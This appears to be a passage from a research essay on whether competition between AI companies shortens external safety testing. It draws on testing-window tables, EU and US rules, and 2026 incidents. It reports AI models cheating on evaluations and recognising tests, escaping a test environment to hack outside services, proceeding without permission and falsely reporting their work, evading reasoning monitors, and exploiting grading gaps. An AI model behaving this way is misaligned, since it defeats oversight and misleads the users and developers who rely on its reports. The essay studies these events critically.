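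Tests are also becoming harder to run, which could limit how long companies can save time by reusing the same test suite. Large tests need so much computing power that they can be too expensive, and Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models cheat more and increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol supports him on cheating. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. It estimated 11 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol if it counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours if it excluded those runs. METR considers none of these numbers robust. For Codex-Max, seven months earlier, counting cheating as success instead of failure raised the estimate only from about 2 hours 40 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes.

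Chan says testers get short windows and limited access because companies let them in voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side". This explains why testers can't insist on more time, but not why they would be getting less than before, since access was voluntary in 2023 too. The testers who complained of shorter windows are unnamed, and Axios doesn't give day counts for particular models. These testers would also benefit from more access, though they may still be right about how much they get.

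### Testing during training

Marius Hobbhahn heads Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. He argues that outside testing should happen while a company trains a model, not just before release. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote in a post that Axios quotes. He says a capable model with bad goals could cause harm during training or internal tests.

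Earlier papers had made parts of this argument. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that tests just before release come too late to stop employees from misusing a model internally or to catch a model misbehaving during training, and that they do little to prevent theft. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), an Apollo Research paper that Hobbhahn co-wrote, describes companies' own use of their most advanced systems as a key source of risk.

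If companies followed this advice, the length of the testing window would become a poor measure of caution. Suppose company A lets outsiders test a model several times during four months of training, then spends one week checking the final version. Company B gives outsiders no access until three weeks before release. If we count from first access, A's window is about 120 days and B's is 21. If we count only tests on the final version, A's window could be 7 days and B's up to 21, so A would look less careful than B even though it was more careful.

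The argument doesn't show that companies have moved their tests forward. METR's exercise in early 2026 wasn't tied to a release, but it lasted four weeks, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists only one other such exercise, from August to October. Pre-release tests also still matter for misuse by the public, which can begin only once the public has access.

### How much time outside testers got

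The table below covers METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. The access times for Anthropic's models come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which miclchen compiled largely from system cards. The GPT-4.5 entry comes from a copy of METR's post on Longterm Wiki. METR (2025) confirms the GPT-5 evaluation, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Opus 5. Dashes mark missing information.

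| Model and release | Tester | Days | Version tested | Restrictions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, Feb 2025 | METR | 7 | Earlier checkpoint | – | Longterm Wiki |
| o3, Apr 2025 | METR | 15 | Earlier checkpoints | Saw only some of OpenAI's own results | OpenAI |
| o3, Apr 2025 | Apollo, UK AISI | – | Early checkpoints and launch candidate | UK AISI got an early version of the safeguards | OpenAI |
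| GPT-5, Aug 2025 | METR | – | – | – | METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sep 2025 | UK AISI | 7 | Early snapshot | Short notice | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sep 2025 | Apollo | Under 7 | – | Short notice | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Nov 2025 | METR | About 14 | Early checkpoint, then final | Late notice of a bug; OpenAI had to approve the report | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Nov 2025 | UK AISI | 8 | – | – | miclchen |
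| Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | – | – | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Apollo | – | – | – | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | METR | – | – | – | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, preview June 2026 | METR | – | Final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | OpenAI had to approve the report | METR |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | UK AISI | – | – | – | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Sep 2026 | METR | – | – | – | METR |

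The known testing windows did not shorten steadily. METR's access to OpenAI's models grew from 7 days to about two weeks during 2025. UK AISI had 7 and then 8 days with Anthropic's models, then only 3 working days with Claude Opus 4.6, but that drop is a single case. The table has no day counts after February 2026, so it can't be used to check what testers told Axios that July.

The Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week with o3, yet METR's work on o3 and o4-mini spanned 15 days. Both can be true if OpenAI gave testers access at different times, or if some testers counted only the days they had with a nearly finished version. A study that used one tester per model could therefore find a sharp fall in testing time or no fall, depending on which tester it picked.

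Testers can also have access to a model for more days than they spend testing it. For Claude Opus 4.5, miclchen quotes a description saying that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had a one-week window that included at least two to three days of red teaming. What testers can see matters as much as how long they have. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR could read the model's raw reasoning, and a day of that may reveal more than several days of reading only its answers.

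The table contains only OpenAI and Anthropic models, so it can't show whether other companies behave differently. METR's list of evaluations includes no Gemini model, although Google took part in the exercise on internal models.

### Does the record fit a better testing process?

Companies can shorten the testing period by testing better or by testing less, but if testing has improved, coverage should stay the same or widen. The evidence is mixed. For o3, OpenAI gave early access to METR, Apollo Research, the security firm Pattern Labs and the British and American government institutes. It also described the tests before GPT-5.6's general release as its most extensive yet. But it moved persuasion risks out of its Preparedness Framework in 2025 and dropped most of its commitment to test fine-tuned versions. METR also narrowed its coverage. It had assessed whether GPT-5 might sabotage work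 inside OpenAI, but left this out for Codex-Max because a convincing answer might need much closer cooperation with the company.

If testing has improved, users and outside researchers shouldn't find more problems after release than they used to, but it is unclear whether they do. A simple count would be misleading because newer models can do more, have more users and are watched more closely, which would raise the number however good the testing was. A fairer measure would be the share of these problems that the older, longer process would have caught. It would also have to include problems that surface before release, such as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test.

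OpenAI separates areas where it has mature evaluations (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) from areas where it is still developing them, such as "sandbagging", when a model deliberately underperforms. The most useful prediction is that companies should save time mostly in the mature areas if testing has become more efficient, whereas testing should shrink in the new areas as well if managers simply brought the launch date forward. METR's work on Codex-Max fits the first pattern, since METR repeated familiar software tests within days but left out the harder question of sabotage. Knowing how many days were spent testing each risk area would allow a proper comparison.

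An area of testing can also stop being mature when models outgrow its tests. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that his company had been asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test. Building it responsibly would mean buying information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw. If testing windows have shrunk because testing has become more efficient, the windows for cybersecurity should get longer again until new tests are ready. If they kept shrinking in 2026, efficiency would be a poor explanation.

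## Regulation and government intervention

Regulation is a poor explanation for the best-known fall in testing time, which was for OpenAI's o3. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, before the EU published its Code, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began, or California passed its law on frontier AI. But since the summer of 2025, new rules have given companies reasons to test, document or delay their models differently, whatever their rivals do. Some of these rules make companies look more careful just as competition tightens, which would hide the effect that race models predict, while others make companies look less careful, which would exaggerate it.

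### Who has to follow the EU rules

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale harms such as chemical or biological attacks. The European Commission says its powers to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

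The EU published the Code on 10 July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. xAI counts as a full signatory for a study of release caution, because the other chapters cover transparency and copyright. Meta still has to meet the AI Act's duties and demonstrate in some other way that it does, so comparing it with the signatories would show the effect of the Code's details rather than EU regulation as a whole.

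### The report to the AI Office

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. They must also send a model report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable, what would change that conclusion and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision to go ahead. It must also describe the safeguards, include any available reports by outside evaluators, and give the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation.

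The company also has to describe the access and resources it gave to its own testers and to outside evaluators. The AI Office should therefore be able to find out how much time testers had with each new model, which outsiders know for only a few models. But the public may never see these figures, because companies only have to publish a summary, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can also remove sensitive commercial information.

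The full report is due by the time the model goes on the market. A company can take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith, but it must immediately send an interim report explaining why it is going ahead and describing any major changes in the wider risks. The absence of a full report on launch day is therefore not always a sign of carelessness.

Rules that require safety documents hide the effect of competition on any proxy that counts those documents. Suppose that close competition alone would cut the share of releases with a safety report from 90 to 60 percent, but a new law raises that share by 30 percentage points. The share stays at 90 percent, and competition seems to have no effect.

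### Time for outside evaluators

Signatories must normally have qualified outside evaluators test a new model. They must give these evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's raw reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators should also get earlier test results, computing power, engineering support and enough time to design, run and analyse their tests. Samwald and colleagues give "at least 20 business days" as an example of enough time for most risks and methods.

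None of the known testing windows since August 2025 reached 20 days, and the longest was METR's, at about two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. This doesn't prove that OpenAI or Anthropic broke the Code, because the 20 days are an example, not a minimum, and evaluators may do some of the work before they get access. Companies can also reuse earlier assessments that still apply, and they may have given other evaluators more time. But the record suggests that the Code had done little to lengthen outside testing by February 2026, six months before the Commission could enforce the rules.

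If enforcement changes this, testing windows will grow for a reason unrelated to rivals, and a study that doesn't account for the Code will underestimate how much competition shortens them. The change could be large, because twenty business days are 28 calendar days, more than half of the 49 days that typically separated OpenAI's main releases in early 2026.

The Code also allows a company to go without outside evaluators if it searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't find qualified ones. The company must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. Testers are already overstretched, so a shortage of evaluators could make outside testing rarer, and a researcher might blame competition instead.

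### Lighter duties for similar models

A company can avoid some of these duties for an incremental release if the release counts as a "similarly safe or safer model". To show this, the company compares the release with a "safe reference model", which must either have been on the market before the Code was published or have gone through a full risk assessment and a report to the AI Office. The company must also have no good reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

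The company compares the new model with the reference model separately for each risk. It must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause that kind of harm. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The company must also know of no other difference, such as one in design or safeguards, that is likely to raise the risk materially. It can disregard small gains in capability if they don't materially increase the risk.

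If a model passes for a given risk, the company doesn't need outside evaluators to test it for that risk. If it passes for every risk, the company also doesn't have to publish a summary or update the model report every six months. The company still has to assess the model and send the AI Office a report that justifies the lighter treatment.

GPT-5.1 might pass this test with GPT-5 as its reference if it was also no better at dangerous tasks. Muse Spark almost certainly couldn't pass with Llama 4 as its reference, because it was much more capable.

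This exemption can make the effect of competition look larger than it is. Suppose a company makes two major releases in one year and has outsiders test both. The next year it again makes two major releases, plus four minor ones that qualify for lighter treatment and go without outside testing. The share of its releases with outside testing falls from 100 to 33 percent, although it still has every major release tested. If rivals also caught up that year, the fall would look like a response to competition.

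This is hard to correct for because the company explains its use of the exemption to the AI Office, not to the public. An outsider who sees a release without external tests or a public summary can't tell whether the company used the exemption or neglected its duties.

The exemption could also allow small gains to add up untested, because the Code doesn't clearly bar companies from using a model that received lighter treatment as the reference for the next one. A reference model needs a full assessment, but the Code doesn't specify whether an assessment counts as full if the company left out the parts it was allowed to skip. Companies must allow a safety margin for uncertainty, which provides some protection. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the duties it skipped.

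The Code does close off one way rivals could directly lower a company's standards. A company normally can't justify lighter testing by pointing out that a competitor has released an equally dangerous model. It can use a model as a reference only if it knows enough about that model's design, capabilities and safeguards. For a rival's model, it would need access to all the information required for a full assessment, including the weights.

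### Releases timed around legal dates

Companies can also change their launch dates to suit the law. A company that put a model on the EU market on 1 August 2025 had two more years to make it comply, whereas a model launched a day later had to comply immediately. Models launched before the Code was published on 10 July could also serve as reference models without going through the Code's full assessment.

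A company that rushed a launch to meet a legal deadline would have less time for testing. If the gap to its rivals was small at the time, the rush would look like a response to competition, and a study would overestimate the race effect. If the company instead waited until after the deadline, for example to finish the required documents, the study would underestimate it. Deadlines can also lead several companies to launch within days of each other, which is easy to mistake for a reaction to each other's releases.

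OpenAI doesn't seem to have taken advantage of the first deadline with GPT-5. It released the model on 7 August 2025, five days too late for the longer transition period. One launch can't show whether other companies did the same, or whether OpenAI tried to launch earlier.

A company had less to gain from launching just before 2 August 2026 because the duties already applied to new models, and the Commission's new powers included ordering a company to withdraw or recall a model already on the market. A company might still have wanted to avoid launching under the closer supervision that followed. But according to the European Commission, the AI Office had held technical talks with providers about compliance since 2025 and planned to continue or intensify them, so the change on that date was less abrupt than it appears.

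### Enforcement up to December 2026

An unenforced rule may have little effect on how companies test, so the strength of any bias depends on how the AI Office has used its powers. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Office can also demand access to a model and require the company to reduce the model's risks.

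The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said the office asked how companies had used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models after release. On 6 November, the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped their test environments, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported.

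News reports in October described the EU as investigating the two companies. In November, Virkkunen told ECO and other journalists that requests for information always come first and that investigations were also possible. The reported investigation therefore seems to have consisted of questions, not a formal case that could lead to a fine. Every step publicly reported up to early December 2026 was a request for information, not a fine, a recall or an order to change a model.

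Virkkunen also described outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the AI Act. That sounds stricter than the Code, which excuses companies from it if a model is similar enough to an earlier one or if they can't find qualified evaluators. If the AI Office applies the stricter view, outside testing could become more common without any change to the Code's text.

It is also unclear how far the AI Act covers models before release. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act applies to models that escape from a test environment. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the EU wouldn't apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. Some legal experts think the Act covers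 only models already on the market. The Code goes further than either view, because its signatories also agree to assess risks during development.

The AI Office may also lack the staff to check what companies send it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate. The report recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Until the AI Office regularly checks the quality of testing, the rules will probably affect how companies document their testing more than how they test.

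### OpenAI's second framework

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) serves as this document and as the public summary of the framework OpenAI must maintain under the EU Code.

OpenAI continues to use its Preparedness Framework, which predates the new document. The company describes the new document as a way to meet "baseline legal requirements", while the Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. A count of OpenAI's published safety frameworks would rise from one to two, but the second exists because of new laws, and much of it describes existing practices.

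Harmful manipulation is an example of how a law can change a company's document without adding a test before release. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025. The EU Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's new framework covers all four, so a checklist of topics would show that the company now considers a risk it had previously left out.

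The Code requires measurable tiers for all four risks. OpenAI defines three tiers of increasingly dangerous capabilities for each risk except manipulation, for which it defines none. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than evaluations before it. OpenAI may be right that manipulation is easier to detect in real use, and it may have given the AI Office more detail than it published. But OpenAI doesn't commit in its public document to any specific test for manipulation before a launch.

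### Does more disclosure mean more care?

Disclosure can make companies more careful if someone uses the information. A manager who has to report that outside evaluators had three days might decide to give them longer. The random samples make it harder for a company to show only its best results, and if an accident happens, the AI Office can challenge the company's written explanation of why the risk was acceptable.

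But a company can also write up the tests it already runs and change nothing else. Disclosure could reduce care if testers spend part of a short testing period filling in forms, or if the threat of fines leads a company to promise less. OpenAI's new framework doesn't settle which of these effects is larger, because a description of a process doesn't show how well the company carries it out.

Researchers should therefore separate proxies that the law directly requires, such as the existence of a framework, from those it leaves largely to companies, such as the number of days of testing. If both improved after a legal deadline, that would be some evidence that the rules had increased care. If only the required documents improved, the rules probably changed little beyond paperwork. The few figures available from the first months of the Code fit the second pattern better, since outside testers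 still had little time while companies' reporting duties grew.

### The US order on early access

The US government took a different approach in 2026 and began to influence release dates directly. On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. Under the scheme, a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly doesn't authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

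An earlier draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). If they wanted a shorter period because their rivals were close, competition helped shape the rule, and the rule would partly mediate competition's effect on care before release. But BGR Group doesn't give the officials' reasons, and companies also have reasons to dislike delays when no rival is near.

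The scheme could add up to a month to a model's testing window, and more if the company releases the model to partners before the public. If researchers don't separate the government's time from the company's own testing time, they will underestimate how much competition reduces the company's caution.

### Why government delays don't count as company caution

Two delays followed in June, but neither came from this scheme, which agencies had until 1 August to design. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations. On 12 June, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls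 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Fable 5 had already been on the market for three days when it was suspended, so the suspension did not delay its release. A researcher who took 1 July as the release date would overstate its testing window by 22 days.

The suspension alone doesn't show that Anthropic was careless or how well it tested Fable 5. The government acted after Amazon researchers got around the model's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It also says it had doubled the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch, which would be a sign of care that a count of days doesn't measure. Anthropic, however, has an obvious interest in defending its launch.

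OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a more difficult case. On 26 June, OpenAI opened the model to a small group of trusted partners and postponed the wider release because the government had asked it to, so the staged access isn't clear evidence that OpenAI chose to be cautious. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that OpenAI said it didn't want such a process to become "the long-term default". OpenAI might have chosen a limited preview anyway, but its objection suggests that it wouldn't have waited as long without the request.

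A delay counts as company caution only if the company would have waited without government pressure. A forced delay can still make a model safer. Anthropic used the suspension to train a new filter that it says blocks the reported method in over 99 percent of cases. That improvement should count in a study of how safe released models are, but should not be credited to Anthropic's own choice of how long to test when studying how companies respond to rivals.

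Counting these government delays as caution would hide the effect of competition particularly well, because they happened when OpenAI and Anthropic were almost tied. The data would show unusually long waits during very close competition, even if both companies had shortened their own tests.

The suspension also affected competition. Anthropic's customers couldn't use its best public model for almost three weeks, but the model's ECI score stayed the same, so rivals may have felt less pressure than the index suggests.

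Government influence on later releases may be harder to spot. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic agreed to coordinate future launches with the government, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security. If Anthropic's testing windows got longer after June 2026, the agreement could be the reason, even without a public order to delay a launch. To tell whether it was, researchers would need to know when Anthropic was ready to release each model as well as when it did.

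## More dangerous models and safety incidents

Companies have their own reasons to take more care as their models become more dangerous, regardless of what regulators do. Models became much better at hacking in the same years that the gap between the leading companies closed, so the increased danger may have made companies more careful while the closer competition may have made them less careful.

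Suppose researchers give a company a caution score of 60. Close rivals lower the score by 10 points, and more dangerous models raise it by 8. The score falls only to 58, so competition seems to have one fifth of its true effect. If more dangerous models had raised the score by 12 instead, the score would have risen, and competition would seem to make companies more careful.

More dangerous models and safety incidents are confounders because they are also linked to close competition. The advances that make models better at hacking spread between companies and help those behind catch up. A company that stops training after an accident also gives its rivals time to catch up.

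### Restrictions and pauses from April to September 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to approved security partners because it was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. About 50 partners used it, and R&D World (2026) reports that it flagged more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser with the model's help. These results suggest the danger was real, although Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons to limit access.

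In July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The models were running without their usual safeguards because OpenAI expected them to stay inside the test environment. Anthropic reported similar incidents, and both companies briefly paused work on new systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow*.

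OpenAI's two-week pause covered only some of its training. The company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for good results) for longer, while smaller runs continued. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* gives two reasons: the breach, and early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking, one above "High". Researchers should record these reasons separately, because an accident also brings bad publicity and legal trouble, which can make a company more careful even if its models are no more dangerous than before.

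OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. OpenAI had said in August that its stricter standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". If that is true, OpenAI accepted a loss while its rivals were close, which is better evidence of caution than a written policy.

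In a later incident, on 20 September, an internal research model that OpenAI had meant to train offline reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

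OpenAI used the pause in training to have AI agents attack its own research systems, and the agents found several ways to reach the internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that the company now trains its most advanced models without internet access until it considers its safeguards adequate.

On 28 September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was better than GPT-6 Astra at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It sometimes continued without asking for permission and gave users a false account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model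 release over safety concerns*).

The shelving shows that a bad test result can still stop a launch when a rival is close. But a model that misreports its own work is also a poor product, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, according to the blogger thezvi. OpenAI also lost fairly little by shelving the model, because it had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier and could reuse the base model for later versions. A company that releases one large model a year would lose far more by shelving that model.

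### The launches of 22 September

On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna within hours. Days earlier, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower progress in AI. The Straits Times says both companies are under pressure to earn returns on huge investments while competing with low-cost models, particularly Chinese ones.

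If ANI's count is right, OpenAI launched its two models two days after it paused training of its most capable ones. But the count may start from the single run that OpenAI stopped on 20 September, and the wider pause could have begun after the launch. Either way, OpenAI was competing hard for customers in the same week that it stopped training over a safety problem.

These facts are easier to reconcile if a company can be more cautious about some models than others. OpenAI and Anthropic restricted or stopped work they considered especially dangerous, but kept competing with cheaper models. Sol and Luna were faster, cheaper versions of GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic said Opus 5.5 came close to its flagship at a lower price. A call to slow the most advanced development doesn't necessarily rule out such releases.

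A cheaper model can still be harmful. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same safeguards as its flagship in cybersecurity, biology and AI model design, which suggests the company saw similar risks in those areas.

The timing alone is weak evidence that either company cut its testing. Companies prepare launches well in advance, and OpenAI could have moved an announcement by a few hours without changing any test. To show that rivalry reduced care, researchers would need to know how long each company had planned to test and whether it stopped early.

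### What followed up to December

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, days before Anthropic's stock market debut. The release came 50 days after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and about two to seven weeks after that model's planned launch. The shelving therefore led to only a short delay.

It is unclear whether OpenAI had fixed the faults. According to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra had similar results to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. But the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of a similar problem. Outsiders would need results from the same tests for all three models to tell whether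 OpenAI had solved the problem or accepted a milder form of it.

GPT-6.2 Astra was also OpenAI's first public release at the High level for AI self-improvement, and in some tests it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. In response, OpenAI increased monitoring and tightened access to versions that refuse fewer hacking requests. Because the model was more dangerous, counting precautions alone would overstate how much safer the release was.

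Outside tests were more favourable. Gray Swan, which tests AI models, measured how often they exploit gaps in a grading system instead of doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 percent, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. The rate was 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6.2 Astra's low figure calls for some caution, because the model showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did.

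OpenAI and Anthropic are in the closest race, yet their models took the top seven places in that comparison. Their models may have behaved better because both companies had suffered embarrassing break-outs, which gave them a strong reason to train such behaviour out. A researcher who compared companies without considering how dangerous their models were might conclude instead that close competition improves behaviour.

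The race stayed close. In September, thezvi had suggested that Anthropic could hold back its next top models because OpenAI's decision had left Anthropic in a strong position. But by mid-November, Anthropic had replaced Claude Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2, which Epoch AI scored about level with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had also shelved only one of its two 6.1 models and released the other, GPT-6.1 Sol.

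### When danger decides whether firms race

So far, danger has only added to caution. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it can also determine whether firms race at all.

Each of the model's two firms chooses how fast its capability grows, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), while the safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. The hazard, the rate at which disaster can strike, is zero until the more capable firm passes the threshold and may then increase as that firm gets further above it.

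A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate *β* with its rival's. If both advance together, each firm's profit grows by *α* − *β* per unit of capability. Firms value profits less the later they arrive. They ignore harm to anyone else, though according to the paper, including it would make restraint easier to sustain.

In the simplest case, the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. Two firms tied at the threshold can race at speed 1, or move at speed *g* and stay safe. Racing makes each firm's profit grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If the hazard is lower than this difference in growth, both firms do better by racing, and they can't sustain a safe pace.

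A second cutoff comes from the case where a firm leads a rival that always races. By slowing to speed *g* at the threshold, the leader avoids risk until the rival catches up, but gives up growth of (1 − *g*)*α*. The whole of *α* counts because the rival advances whatever the leader does. If the hazard is higher than this cutoff, the leader benefits from slowing down even though the rival never does.

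With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, which the paper uses in one of its examples, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1:

| Hazard | Which pattern can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing |

If the hazard rises with distance, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally profitable. At an effective hazard of 0.9, two tied firms each get a payoff of 0.400 if both pace and 0.345 if both race. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets only 0.340, so it races too. Equally close firms facing the same danger may therefore race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

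Faster safety progress makes pacing more likely, because it reduces how much growth a firm gives up by staying safe. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 would lower the cutoffs to 0.2 and 0.4. A firm far above the threshold can be less likely to pace, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long. "More danger" can therefore mean a higher hazard, which favours restraint, or more unsolved safety problems, which can undermine it.

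Secrecy also matters most when the hazard is moderate. If firms learn about each other's progress only after a delay, they can still sustain pacing when the hazard is high enough, however long the delay, but not when it is low. At moderate hazard levels, pacing lasts only if the delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the delay.

OpenAI's pauses look somewhat like the leading firm in the model waiting for safety to catch up. But OpenAI paused after accidents, first for two weeks and then for 11 days, and both companies kept selling their AI models. The Hugging Face breach was also far less severe than the disaster in the model, which ends every firm's profits. The model has no prices and no third firm, so it can't explain why the companies launched cheaper AI models while parts of their development were on hold. It is more useful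 as a warning that the effect of close competition may depend on how dangerous firms think their AI models are.

### Danger as a confounder and as a condition

If danger is only a confounder, close rivals reduce caution by the same amount at every level of danger, and adjusting for danger reveals the full effect. If danger also changes the effect, close rivals may reduce caution a lot when models are fairly safe and hardly at all when models are dangerous, in which case a single average would describe neither situation well.

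The table continues the example from the start of the section.

| Situation | Caution if danger is only a confounder | Caution if danger also weakens the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Distant rivals, low danger | 60 | 60 |
| Close rivals, low danger | 50 | 50 |
| Close rivals, high danger | 58 | 58 |
| Distant rivals, high danger | 68 | 61 |

At low danger, close rivals lower caution by 10 units in both columns. At high danger, they lower it by 10 units in the first column but only 3 in the second. The columns differ only in the last row, where a company has dangerous models and distant rivals, so researchers who never observe such a company can't tell the two columns apart.

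The real record has the same gap. GPT-4 had a large lead and roughly fits the first row. o3 fits the second, because Google was close behind and OpenAI found no High risk. GPT-6 Astra fits the third. Claude Mythos Preview might have come closest to the fourth if Anthropic was far ahead in hacking ability that spring, but OpenAI also had a restricted hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

The growing danger of models is therefore unlikely to have hidden much of competition's effect in the period between the releases of GPT-4 and o3. It is a much more serious problem for data from 2026, when OpenAI had both a Critical model and a close rival.

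Adjusting for safety incidents is riskier than adjusting for a model's capabilities. Competition may lead a company to neglect the security of its test environments, which may lead to a breach and then a pause. The breach would then be a mediator, so holding it fixed would remove part of competition's effect from the estimate. A measure of caution also shouldn't let the pause offset the earlier neglect. Researchers could avoid both problems by measuring danger with capability tests and by recording a company's precautions before an incident separately from its response afterwards.

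## When less caution is what closes the gap

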